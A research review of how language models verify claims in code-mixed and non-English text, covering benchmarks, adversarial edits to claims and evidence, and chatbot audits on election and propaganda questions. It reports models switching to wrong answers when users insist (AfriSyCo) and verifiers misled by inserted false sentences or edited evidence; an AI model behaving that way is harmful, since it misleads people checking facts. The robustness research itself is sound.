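For *IndicClaimBuster*, Pal, Jana and Das (2025) assembled 9,153 claims in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish. Headlines from reputable sources are nearly all true, so they had GPT-4.1 mini turn each true claim into a false one by changing names, places, dates or numbers. The model wrote 3,572 of the 3,633 refuted claims in English, Hindi and Bengali, but 300 of the 1,124 refuted claims in the code-mixed Hinglish part are real tweets.

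This difference alone could produce the gap. A program could ignore the evidence and answer "refuted" whenever a claim reads as if GPT-4.1 mini wrote it. If it always recognised the model's style, its macro-F1 would be at least 98 in English, Hindi and Bengali. On the code-mixed claims, it would accept all 300 false tweets and score 84.6, the same as the best real verifier. The match may be a coincidence, but the style does look recognisable. In the paper's Hindi and Bengali examples, the rewritten headline ends with a full stop and the original does not.

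Tweets are also harder to judge than headlines. One of the "claims" opens with a question about whether Christianity teaches people to cheat, followed by an assertion that converts describe themselves in official documents as Hindus from disadvantaged castes. The false version changes only the caste category.

The smaller dataset avoids part of this problem. *Towards Inclusive Fact-Checking* (Pal, Jana and colleagues, 2025) kept the real claims unchanged and used GPT-4o mini to rewrite the evidence so that it contradicted them. Another 967 English claims with evidence, written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, were used only for training. The best code-mixed score is 2 points below the best Hindi score, a gap that could easily be chance because the code-mixed test has only 162 items. Two of the five verifiers did better on Hinglish than on Hindi, including the small multilingual DistilBERT, which scored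 78.2 on Hinglish and 64.8 on Hindi.

Both papers also test a simple word-matching method, and their scores for it match to two decimal places in all four languages. Since the test sets differ in size, at least one set of figures is probably wrong.

### The same questions in pure and mixed form

The controlled comparisons come from tasks related to claim checking. *Lost in the Mix* (Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used reading comprehension, exam questions and natural language inference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet created the mixed text by putting nouns from one language into sentences in another, in both directions. The table shows average accuracy for English and Arabic.

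| Model | Arabic | Arabic with English nouns | English with Arabic nouns | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 44% | 48% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 48% | 47% | 57% |
| ALLaM 7B (built for Arabic) | 51% | 52% | 55% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 66% | 66% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63% | 66% | 65% | 69% |

Every model does worse on both mixtures than on pure English, but better than on pure Arabic. The gain over Arabic is largest for models that handle Arabic poorly. The Nepali post about lemon and dengue resembles the second column.

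A mixture can also be harder than either language alone, but only slightly. Qwen 2.5 72B scored 68% in French and 69% in English, but 65% in English with French nouns. Llama 3.1 70B scored 67% in German and 70% in English, but 66% in English with German nouns. Both models are strong in these languages, so English words helped little and the foreign nouns mostly made the task harder. Using English nouns in French sentences did not lower either model's score.

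The loss depends partly on the prompt. When Mohamed and colleagues told Qwen 2.5 72B that the text mixed English with another language, its score on mixed English rose from about 65% to 70–72%, above its score on plain English without the instruction. But the same instruction lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score on English with Chinese nouns from 67% to 50%.

The benefit is much larger in Indian languages. For their IndicKLAR benchmark, Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models 2,619 factual questions in English, in Indian languages and, for eleven of those languages, in a mixed form. The mixed questions keep the Indian language's grammar and script but use English, in Latin letters, for the main content words. Accuracy on the mixed questions was within about 5 points of English on average, while accuracy in the Indian languages was up to 50 points lower.

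A likely reason is that the mixed question gives the name of the person or place in English. Piratla and colleagues found that keeping names in their original form restored much of the accuracy lost in translation. In these questions, the name is often the most informative part. The benefit may be smaller for a claim whose key terms are in Hindi, such as the name of a village council or a local welfare scheme. The mixed questions would also be easier if English answers count as correct.

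Mazumder and colleagues also left the questions in the Indian language but told the models to convert them silently, either into a mixed form or fully into English. The mixed-form instruction alone corrected the large majority of the wrong answers that either instruction corrected, so converting fully into English added little. Silent conversion helped the larger models more than the smaller ones, but the largest has only 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether much stronger models would also benefit.

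A third study seems to contradict this, with an average loss of about 11%, but that is a relative loss and amounts to little more than 2 points on average. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 mix English with twelve other languages in a set of difficult factual questions. GPT-4.1's score fell from 40.1 to 36.8, and the average over eleven models fell from 16.9 to about 14.6.

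The study also compared the mixed questions only with English versions, not with versions in plain Hindi or Korean. The result therefore shows that mixed questions are harder than English ones, as the other studies also found, but it can't show that they are harder than Hindi or Korean ones.

### How artificial mixing can distort the result

Software generated nearly all the mixed text in these controlled tests, which can make mixing look more harmful than it is. A program may switch languages where no bilingual speaker would, or choose the wrong sense of a word. The original label may no longer fit the claim, as with a bad translation.

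Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, give an idea of how often the results are poor. They mixed Romanian news sentences with English, German, French or Italian in four ways:

- **Random:** translating half the words, chosen at random.
- **Phrases:** translating key phrases that make sense by themselves.
- **Grammar:** translating a complete grammatical unit, which a parser identifies.
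- **Language model:** having Gemma 3 27B write the whole mixed sentence.

Human reviewers then checked 715 of the sentences and kept only 391. The random method often breaks the grammar of both languages, so a model that fails on randomly mixed sentences may still do well on those that bilingual people write.

Human ratings in Winata and colleagues' study suggest that errors in the questions' meaning also lower scores. Speakers of Toba Batak, a language of Indonesia, rated the Toba Batak mixture about 2.7 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning, while Indonesian speakers rated the Indonesian mixture about 4.9. GPT-4.1 scored 33.6 on the Toba Batak mixture and 38.5 on the Indonesian one. Some of the lost points are probably due to errors by GPT-5.2, which wrote the questions.

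Unnatural mixing isn't always harder for models. Winata and colleagues also compared mixtures that follow English grammar with mixtures that follow the other language's grammar. People rated the English-grammar mixtures much less natural (3.0 against 3.9 out of 5), but the models did slightly better on them (14.9 against 14.4). Mohamed and colleagues expected random swaps to do more damage than grammatical noun swaps, but found about the same loss from both. The random version replaced only about a fifth of the words, so the two may have involved different amounts of mixing.

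Generated text can also make language mixing look easier to handle than it is, because it usually has full sentences and consistent spelling. The mixed questions in IndicKLAR come from 100 templates that reviewers checked for fluency. A hurried tweet would be harder to read in any language.

### Script and spelling

Many Hinglish posts are entirely in Latin letters, which adds a change of script to the mixing. Tan and Joty separated the two effects by running their English-Hindi attack twice, once with the Hindi words in Devanagari and once with them in Latin letters. XLM-R large's accuracy was 61.4% with Devanagari and 42.0% with Latin letters, and XLM-R base's was 48.6% and 30.0%. Script therefore made a large difference to the accuracy of these older models, at least under attack.

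The effect of mixing languages varies among newer models. Winata and colleagues tested mixed questions in four Indian languages (Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu) in both scripts. The table shows the average scores across the four languages.

| Model | Original script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.9 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 22.8 | 20.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 17.1 | 13.3 |

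Using Latin letters made no difference to GPT-4.1's score, slightly raised Llama's, and lowered the scores of OpenAI's two open models. The smaller open model's score fell by over a third in Marathi but rose a little in Urdu.

Changing the script without adding English words doesn't seem to help much. In Mazumder and colleagues' experiment, models scored 10 to 20 points higher on code-mixed questions than on questions that were fully romanised or in the original script. That comparison may understate the benefit of romanisation, because the models' own romanisations were often poor. One model rendered the Assamese for "Byelorussian Soviet" as "Bairrashiyaaon Choviyee", which hardly anyone would recognise.

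A verifier can also fail on romanised text because it was trained on too little of it. In *Towards Inclusive Fact-Checking*, MuRIL, a model built for Indian languages, scored 73.7 in Hindi but only 36.7 on romanised Hinglish, where it labelled most claims as refuted. Its training data in that study included 159 code-mixed items. In *IndicClaimBuster*, with roughly ten times as many, it scored 84.2, close to the best verifier. The later result suggests that MuRIL can probably handle romanised Hinglish, although the two studies also differ in how the verifier combines claim and evidence.

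*Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on seven tasks, including sentiment, mathematics and natural language inference, written in romanised mixtures of English with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil. Each task had three levels of mixing, labelled 25%, 50% and 75%, with more of the English words replaced at each level.

| Model | English | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
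| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.7% | 63.4% | 61.9% | 61.2% |
| Sarvam-30B (built for Indian languages) | 64.2% | 59.8% | 57.3% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.6% | 51.5% | 50.6% | 50.5% |

Most of the loss comes at the first step, which introduces mixing, Latin spellings of Indian words and an instruction to answer in the same style all at once. The table therefore can't show which of them is responsible. The later steps also add less mixing than their names suggest, since the measured index of mixing rises only from 0.25 to 0.36. Three different models (Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B) have exactly the same scores throughout, which is another reason to treat the results with some caution.

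None of these studies measures the effect of spelling on its own. Das and colleagues deliberately kept the natural variation in how people romanise words, but they did not test the same sentences with standard spelling. Comparing "hunchha", "huncha" and "hunxa" in otherwise identical Nepali claims would take little work.

Spelling may do more harm when a model searches for evidence than when it judges the claim. In *IndicClaimBuster*, the best search model overall placed the correct passage among its first five results for 70% of English claims, 78% of Hindi claims and 24% of the romanised tweets. When XLM-R used the top three results instead of the correct passage, its macro-F1 fell from 93.6 to 90.0 in English and from 84.6 to 71.0 on the tweets. A search model that doesn't recognise a misspelled name is unlikely to find the correct passage, though informal wording and vague claims could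 also explain some of the difference.

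## Whether manipulation works better outside English

Almost all research on attacking verifiers uses English. Liu and colleagues survey 53 attacks, of which 38 alter or invent claims, 13 tamper with the evidence, and two do both. Most experiments use FEVER, and the main exception is the Chinese study by Zhang and colleagues. Only 13 of the attacks have defences, and these defences were all tested on English data. The survey's open problems include images, video and facts that change over time, but not other languages.

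A few newer tests, and some on related tasks, offer early evidence on whether the same edit does more damage in other languages than in English.

### Measuring the extra loss

As a formula, the extra loss under attack is:

$$\text{extra loss} = (S_L - S'_L) - (S_E - S'_E)$$

Here $S$ is the score before the edit, $S'$ is the score after it, $L$ is the other language and $E$ is English. A positive result means that the edit lowers the score more in the other language than in English.

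Other measures can rank the languages differently. Take an invented verifier that judges 100 claims in each of three languages:

| | Right before | Of those, still right | Corrected by the edit | Right after | Absolute loss | Relative loss | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 30 points | 33% | 33% |
| Nepali | 50 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 20 points | 40% | 40% |
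| Hindi | 60 | 30 | 12 | 42 | 18 points | 30% | 50% |

English has the largest absolute loss, 10 points more than Nepali and 12 more than Hindi. Nepali has the largest relative loss, and Hindi has the highest attack success rate. The edit overturns half of the correct verdicts in Hindi and a third in English. The Hindi loss looks small because the edit also corrects 12 wrong verdicts.

A low starting score also limits how far the score can fall (a floor effect). A verifier that gets 18% of claims right cannot lose more than 18 points. The floor is often above zero because guessing gets some claims right. With three equally common labels, guessing is right about 33% of the time, so a verifier that starts at 45% loses only about 12 points if an edit reduces it to guessing. A small loss in a language the verifier handles poorly therefore doesn't show that it resists manipulation.

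The attack success rate avoids this limit, but guessing distorts it too. A verifier that picks at random between two labels reverses half of its correct verdicts when asked a second time, even if the claim is unchanged.

### Corrupted evidence in four languages

After testing Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with intact articles, Shah damaged the articles in four ways:

- **Random drop:** deleting sentences at random.
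- **Targeted drop:** deleting the sentences most similar to the claim.
- **Misleading edit:** changing important details in the sentences most similar to the claim.
- **Replacement mix:** replacing sentences with random ones in the same language.

Each method had two strengths, 40% and 70%. Misleading edits did the most damage and replacement mix the least. At 40% strength, replacement mix lowered Llama's German accuracy by less than 4 points, while random drop lowered it by 21. The table shows the effect of misleading edits on Llama.

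| | Intact evidence | Edited, 40% | Edited, 70% | Loss at 70% | Relative loss at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0% | 22.1% | 16.8% | 63.2 points | 79% |
| German | 70.5% | 30.5% | 24.2% | 46.3 points | 66% |

In these figures, the loss is larger in English than in German by either measure, and Llama ends up more accurate in German. This goes against Shah's conclusion that losses grow as a language's resources decrease.

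For Greek and Romanian, Shah shows the scores on corrupted evidence only as bars in charts, but the scores on intact evidence limit how far accuracy could have fallen. Llama started at 24.7% in Greek and 17.9% in Romanian, so it must have lost far fewer percentage points there than in English. Its relative loss could exceed the English one only if accuracy fell to about 5% or less in Greek and 4% or less in Romanian.

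Shah also reports that the absolute gap between high- and low-resource languages grows as the corruption gets worse. That cannot be true of Llama under the strongest misleading edit. With intact evidence, English and Romanian were 62 points apart. After the edit, English fell to 16.8% and Romanian accuracy also declined, so the two can be at most 17 points apart.

A lower score on this test probably does not mean a worse verifier either. None of the claims is true, and the scores may only count "refuted" verdicts. But if an edit makes the article support the claim, the correct answer is "supported", and if the decisive sentences are missing, it is "not enough evidence". A verifier that reads English carefully should therefore lose many points on this test, while one that ignored the article and always answered "refuted" would lose none.

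The quality of the explanations gives Shah's conclusion more support. Shah hand-graded Llama's explanations for 15 claims per language before seeing the grades from two judge models. The scale runs from 5 to 25, and the table compares intact evidence with the strongest misleading edit.

| | Shah's grade | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17.7 → 13.3 | 19.3 → 15.8 | 18.8 → 14.7 |
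| German | 17.5 → 15.1 | 18.1 → 13.5 | 17.8 → 14.0 |
| Greek | 15.5 → 10.7 | 15.3 → 11.0 | 16.1 → 11.1 |
| Romanian | 12.4 → 7.6 | 13.8 → 7.7 | 13.0 → 7.3 |

Both judge models' grades fell more in Greek and Romanian than in English. Shah's own grades fell by 4.8 points in both Greek and Romanian and by 4.4 in English, which is hardly a difference with so few claims.

### The same number edits in English and Spanish

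Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, changed the numbers in English and Spanish claims without changing the evidence. Some edits kept the claim's meaning, such as writing "3.5%" as "three point five percent". Others made a true claim false, such as writing "3.5%" as "thirty-five percent", to test whether the verifier detects the error.

Qwen3-8B was tested with only a prompt, and again after fine-tuning on original and edited English claims. The table shows how often each version recognised that a true claim had become false.

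| Edit | Prompted, English | Prompted, Spanish | Fine-tuned, English | Fine-tuned, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "About" plus a wrong number | 85.1% | 73.0% | 95.7% | 98.1% |
| Wrong number, switched between digits and words | 69.6% | 80.0% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| Range that excludes the right number | 82.4% | 82.5% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| Sign reversed (5% becomes −5%) | 27.3% | 35.3% | 98.1% | 100.0% |
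| Random number | 87.0% | 76.1% | 99.5% | 96.3% |

The prompted model did worse in Spanish than in English on two kinds of edit, better on two and about the same on one. These figures exclude answers in the wrong format, which were 76% of the Spanish answers and about 18% of the English ones. If those answers are counted as wrong, the model caught only 18% of the Spanish edits, while its English score was still around 50% or higher. This gap may have little to do with understanding Spanish, since with another prompt, tested in English, 97% of the rejected answers contained a valid verdict inside a longer reply.

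The fine-tuned verifier accepted 93% of the original true claims in English and 91% after edits that kept them true. In Spanish, Aarnes and Setty's totals imply that it accepted about 87% of the originals and 80% of the edited versions. The edits therefore lowered acceptance by roughly 5 points more in Spanish than in English. For the prompted model, the difference was about 4 points, based on the minority of Spanish claims for which it gave a usable answer. Either difference could be due to chance, since the Spanish set has only 200 true claims, or to the different claims used in each language.

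The fine-tuning results suggest that training a verifier in English also improves it in other languages. After training on edited English claims, the verifier scored 97% on Spanish claims that an edit had made false, about the same as in English. Spanish is an easy case because it has plenty of training text and uses the same digits and alphabet as English, so the improvement might carry over less well to Amharic.

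The fine-tuned verifier's accuracy did not carry over to English edits that changed the number in the evidence instead of the claim. It was right 78% of the time on these, compared with 91% for the prompted model. It accepted "$24.9 million" as support for a claim of "more than $25 million", apparently because the numbers were close. Training on both kinds of edit raised accuracy to 98% on each.

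Fine-tuning only on unedited claims made the verifier easy to mislead. It accepted 96% of the original true claims but caught only 9% of the edits that made them false. A verifier fine-tuned on the few labelled claims available in a low-resource language could have the same weakness, even if it scores well on ordinary tests.

Stronger models still have some of these weaknesses in English. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro caught 86% to 93% of wrong numbers in most forms, but only 39% of reversed signs.

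### False sentences in seven languages

Rosenthal, Bornea and Sil (2021) ran the earliest multilingual test of this kind in *Are Multilingual BERT models robust?*, using a model that finds the answer to a question in a passage. They inserted a false sentence built from the question into the passage. For "What is the oldest cafe in Paris?", the sentence might name a random person or company as the oldest cafe. In milder versions, they changed a name in the part taken from the question or left out the false answer.

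Each question and each passage is in one of seven languages (English, German, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, Vietnamese or Chinese), which gives 49 combinations. The table shows F1, which here measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one. The first column is for English only, and the other two are averages over all combinations.

| Inserted sentence | English only | All combinations, sentence in the question's language | All combinations, sentence in the passage's language |
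|---|---|---|---|
| False answer, same question | 80.4 → 11.8 | 52.1 → 7.5 | 52.1 → 24.8 |
| False answer, changed name | 80.4 → 37.9 | 52.1 → 15.7 | 52.1 → 36.3 |
| No answer, same question | 80.4 → 60.0 | 52.1 → 26.8 | 52.1 → 39.5 |
| No answer, changed name | 80.4 → 56.2 | 52.1 → 24.8 | 52.1 → 41.0 |

When the false sentence is in the question's language, the strongest attack lowers the score by 69 points in English and 45 across all combinations. The relative loss is about 85% in both cases, so the smaller absolute loss may only reflect the lower starting score. The two attacks without an answer lower the score by 3 to 5 points more across all combinations than in English. But when the false sentence is in the passage's language, every attack lowers the score less than in English, in both absolute and relative terms. Whether manipulation works better outside English can therefore depend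 on the language of the false sentence.

Attack sentences in English were especially effective. The strongest attack left the model with a score of 17.2 when the sentence was always in English, 23.2 when it was in German and 29.5 when it was in Chinese. This is probably partly because the model had learned the task from English questions. If current verifiers behave similarly, a falsehood inserted into a Hindi article could be more effective in English than in Hindi.

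As with the number edits, a defence trained in English helped in other languages. Training on one set of English attack examples raised the score from 15.7 to 44.5 when the attack sentences were in the question's language, but lowered the score without an attack by 2 points. Another version of the model, trained on translated questions and attacks, scored 57.6 under this attack and 57.9 without it. These models are old and small, but the results suggest that translated attack examples can provide much of the protection that English ones don't.

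### Insisting on a wrong answer

A user can also mislead a model just by telling it that a false claim is true. Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026) tested this in *AfriSyCo* by asking seven open models 100 multiple-choice questions in Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Swahili, Twi and Yoruba. When a model chose the right option, they named a wrong one and asked again.

In the main experiment, the questions and options were in the African language and the follow-up was in English. The table shows how often the models switched to the named option.

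| The follow-up names the wrong option as | No request to verify | Request to verify independently |
|---|---|---|
| A possible answer | 54.1% | 26.8% |
| The correct answer | 74.7% | 67.0% |

Calling the option correct raised the rate by 30 points on average. Asking the model to verify independently helped a lot when the user only suggested the option, but much less when the user insisted on it. In a separate test on questions the models had initially answered wrong, insisting on the right answer had about as much effect as insisting on another wrong one.

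The models answered only 1,415 of the 4,200 first questions in these languages correctly, or 34%, when guessing would give 25%. If they guessed whenever they did not know, about two-thirds of their correct answers were luck, and a lucky guess should be easy to overturn. But insisting had a slightly larger effect, 35 points, on the 611 answers that stayed correct after the researchers reordered the options, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

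These results don't show that insisting works better in African languages, because there were no English questions for comparison. In a second experiment with follow-ups in the African languages, the models immediately switched to the named option 48% of the time when told it was correct, compared with 67% and 75% for the English follow-ups. English may influence these models more, as it did in Rosenthal and colleagues' tests, but the follow-ups also differed in wording.

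When Awuni and colleagues rephrased one Twi follow-up, Qwen3-8B chose the wrong option in 4% of cases instead of 71%. Researchers who test only one translation of each prompt could easily mistake an effect of phrasing for an effect of language.

### Edits that exist in only some languages

Many attacks have no exact equivalent in another language. An attack that changes capitalization can't be carried over to the Arabic, Amharic or Devanagari scripts, which have no capital letters. Yoruba has marks for tone and vowel quality, but writers often leave them out online, which makes "ọkọ" (husband) and "ọkọ̀" (vehicle) look the same. The number "1.500" means one and a half in English but fifteen hundred in Spanish or German. A direct translation of an English attack would miss these differences.

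Some language-specific errors do little harm. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn, 2025) tested ten kinds of edit on Polish text. One removes diacritics, the marks on letters such as "ą", which can turn "kąt" (angle) into "kat" (executioner). The tasks were sorting reviews, finding unfair contract terms and detecting cyberbullying, so this is only indirect evidence about verifiers.

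Removing diacritics had the lowest attack success rate of the ten edits in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. For Mistral 7B, the rate ranged from 0.3% to 2.7%, compared with 3% to 36% for replacing letters at random. Polish speakers often leave out diacritics when typing quickly, so models have probably seen many examples of this in training. Some words have no diacritics to remove, so this edit may also have changed less of the text.

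The Polish results also show that low accuracy does not reliably predict how easily a model changes its answers. On a two-label task about contract terms, Llama 3.1 8B was right only 45% of the time and Mistral 7B only 54%. Removing diacritics reversed 22% of Llama's correct answers but only 1% of Mistral's.

Researchers have started to design edits for other scripts. In *IndicDetect*, Devalla, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested programs that detect AI-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil. Their edits include alternative spellings, optional diacritics, and deletions that respect the way these scripts combine consonants and vowel signs. The detectors' performance fell most in Hindi, although Hindi has more text online than the other two. The amount of training text may therefore be a poor guide to how well a detector resists manipulation, but this test doesn't compare the results with English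 either.

A fair comparison should separate edits that are possible in every language, such as adding an irrelevant sentence, from those possible only in some, such as removing tone marks or varying the romanisation. For the first group, it is meaningful to measure how much more accuracy a model loses in another language than in English. The second group has no English loss to subtract, so the useful figure is the attack success rate in the language itself.

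### An experiment that would answer the question

The 848 parallel health claims in *AfrIFact*, by Azime and colleagues, would be a good starting point. Researchers could apply the same kinds of edits in English and in each African language, with several wordings of each edit and prompt.

Native speakers would need to check that the edits don't change the correct verdicts and that the edited claims are about equally easy to understand in each language. If English readers still judged 95% of the misspelled claims correctly but Twi readers only 80%, the Twi misspellings would be too severe for a fair comparison. The test should also include some edits that do change the correct verdict, because otherwise a verifier that always gave the same answer would appear perfectly resistant to manipulation.

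The verifier should judge each unedited claim twice, to show how often its verdict changes without any attack. The main comparison should use claims that it judges correctly in both languages before the edit, so that a low starting score in one language doesn't hide a difference. Refusals and badly formatted answers need their own column, as the Spanish results show.

Suppose an edit changes whether the verdict is right for about a quarter of the claims in each language. With all 848 claims, the test could reliably detect an extra loss of about 7 points, but with 190 claims per language, as in Shah's study, the extra loss would have to be about 14 points to be reliably detected.

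GPT-5.2 would be especially useful to test in Amharic, because its accuracy there was close to its English accuracy, so a floor effect could not hide a difference. If the same edits overturned many more of its verdicts in Amharic than in English, that would strongly support the view that changing the language brings back old weaknesses. If they overturned about as many in both languages, and more only in languages where the model was already weak, the additional overturned verdicts would seem to be another symptom of weak language ability.

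## Whether current chatbots still check claims worse outside English

Most of the tests so far used small open models, which judged claims from memory or from evidence that researchers supplied. Someone who doubts a claim is more likely to ask a commercial chatbot, which runs on a stronger model and can search the web. GPT-5.2's small gap on African health claims is encouraging for such products, but in that test it received the right article and didn't have to find it.

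More people are getting news from chatbots. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, cites a survey of 48 countries in which 7% of people, and up to 15% of those under 25, used AI assistants for news every week. A year later, Ahmad and colleagues cite a survey that puts the figure at 10%. In the United States, about 10% of people get news from chatbots and 60% read AI-written summaries of search results, according to *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026).

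### Election questions in English and Spanish

In mid-June 2026, De la Fuente and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches disinformation and extremism, tested six chatbots that could search the web. They asked each chatbot 200 questions about elections in ten US states, once in English and once in Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Of the 200 questions, 150 asked for ordinary information, such as whether people can vote by mail in a given state. The other 50 contained a false or misleading claim, for instance about votes by noncitizens or tampering with voter rolls.

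The table shows how often the chatbots answered the ordinary questions accurately and completely. (The Spanish figures for Gemini, Grok and Sonnet follow from the drops and the overall average that the researchers give.)

| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | about 63% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
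| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |
| All six | 71% | 55% |

The overall gap is 16 percentage points. About ten of those points come from Spanish answers that got the main point right but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline or the option of casting a provisional ballot. The rest come from outdated or wrong answers, which were 12% of answers in English and 18% in Spanish. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, so length doesn't explain the omissions. Literal translation caused some of the problems, such as confusing polling places with county election offices.

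De la Fuente and colleagues expect the gap to persist as models improve, because they think the models left out details they had learned. Their results are mixed. GPT-5.5, the most accurate model, also had the smallest gap, at 11 answers out of 150. But Gemini 3.5 Flash was nearly as accurate in English and scored more than 20 points lower in Spanish. The researchers asked each question once per language, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

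The gap almost disappeared on the false claims, which the chatbots refuted in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, a difference of about six answers in 300. Gemini and Grok did equally well in both languages, and Muse Spark did better in Spanish (82% against 76%). The chatbots endorsed the false claim in four English answers and seven Spanish ones. A language model graded the answers. Analysts rechecked 5% of them and estimated its accuracy at 92% to 100%, so grading errors alone could produce a two-point difference.

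This half of the study is much closer to claim checking than the half with the 16-point gap. Spanish speakers still got less help verifying the answers, because one in six Spanish replies to the false claims had no linked sources, compared with about 3% of English replies. Many of the claims were old controversies that journalists had already debunked at length. The chatbots did worse on vaguer claims in both languages. Only Grok refuted a claim about "ballot harvesting", the collection of other people's ballots, in North Carolina.

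The researchers also tested five of the models through developer interfaces rather than the consumer apps a voter would use, and these interfaces may lack the apps' election safeguards. They typed the questions into Meta's chatbot by hand.

### Newer falsehoods, in English and Mandarin

Recent propaganda is harder to check than old election rumours. The American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, on *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They chose 15 false narratives that had appeared since December 2025 and served the interests of China, Iran or Russia. In mid-July 2026, they put two English questions about each narrative to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. One question was neutral and the other assumed the falsehood was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic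 Ukrainian monastery, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it.

The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted the other answers as failures, which included muddled answers as well as ones that repeated the falsehood outright. Meta AI, for instance, passed on an invented magazine report about Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally, and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. NPR names the chatbots but not their model versions.

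NewsGuard ran a comparison with Mandarin at about the same time. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false pro-China claims, again with a neutral and a leading question about each. The table shows how often the chatbots repeated the false claims.

| Subject of the false claims | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
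| Events in the West | 15% | 25% |
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |
| All | 24% | 33% |

(The two Mandarin figures average between 31% and 32%, so the true overall gap may be slightly smaller than nine points.)

One of the claims was that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. Mistral's chatbot rejected this claim in English for lack of credible evidence, but in Mandarin it answered yes and cited Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

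A nine-point gap is about 20 answers out of 220. All 220 concern the same ten claims, so another ten claims could give a noticeably different result. The figures for individual chatbots are even less reliable. Meta AI had the largest relative gap, with error rates of 10% in English and 25% in Mandarin, but those rates represent only two errors and five. Eight of the chatbots did worse in Mandarin, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English.

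The audit may also have used some outdated models, or its list of versions may be out of date. Lin and Blachez list ChatGPT-5.5, which was current, alongside Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, but ISD had tested Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash a month earlier.

The gap has probably narrowed since early 2025, but by how much is unclear. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) reported failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese for the ten leading chatbots of January 2025. French had the lowest rate of the seven languages, 34%, according to the company's press release, *AI's Multilingual Failure* (2025). Those rates include refusals to answer, whereas the 2026 figures count only false information. As with GPT-4o's many "no verdict" answers, this affects the comparison, since a chatbot that stopped declining could have a lower failure rate by the 2025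 measure but give false information more often.

### Russian propaganda

The results for Russian propaganda depend largely on who made the chatbot. In *I tested Russia's AI*, Samokhodskyi asked six chatbots about seven facts of the war in Ukraine, such as who committed the Bucha massacre. He asked each question in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and Euronews (2026) dates the results to January 2026. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok were right 86% to 95% of the time and endorsed no propaganda in any language. Their main fault was false balance, such as saying that who provoked the war depends on one's perspective.

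DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian, but used Kremlin terms in two of its seven Russian answers (29%), for instance calling the invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation". Alice, the chatbot of the Russian company Yandex, endorsed propaganda in six of its seven Russian answers and refused to answer six of the seven English questions.

Samokhodskyi recorded Alice writing a correct answer about Bucha and then, seconds later, replacing it with a refusal, so its behaviour is not a failure to understand Russian or to know the facts. The difference between languages seems to be a decision by the company, which more training data or translation would not change. The same may be true of some of DeepSeek's errors in Mandarin, where it repeated half of the pro-China falsehoods in NewsGuard's audit.

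An earlier ISD study found very little difference between languages. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, put 15 questions about the war to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek V3.2 in each of five languages. Russian state-linked sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian, 9 each in German and French, and, judging from the overall total, about 11 in English. The wording of the question had a larger effect. Such sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded material for a pro-Russian view.

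Those figures count citations, not errors, and a chatbot can cite a Russian state outlet to contradict it. The study also left out Russian, the language in which Kremlin sources are most plentiful. Its results therefore don't conflict with those for DeepSeek and Alice.

The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes a mid-2026 benchmark from the Institute of the Estonian Language that tested how well models resist Russian propaganda without web search. The institute asked 60 models, in three languages, 75 questions about 14 propaganda narratives. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each answer from 1, for repeating Russian talking points, to 5. Claude Fable 5 came first with an overall score of 95.2, followed by Claude Opus 4.7. Mistral's models, including Medium 3.5, finished in the bottom third.

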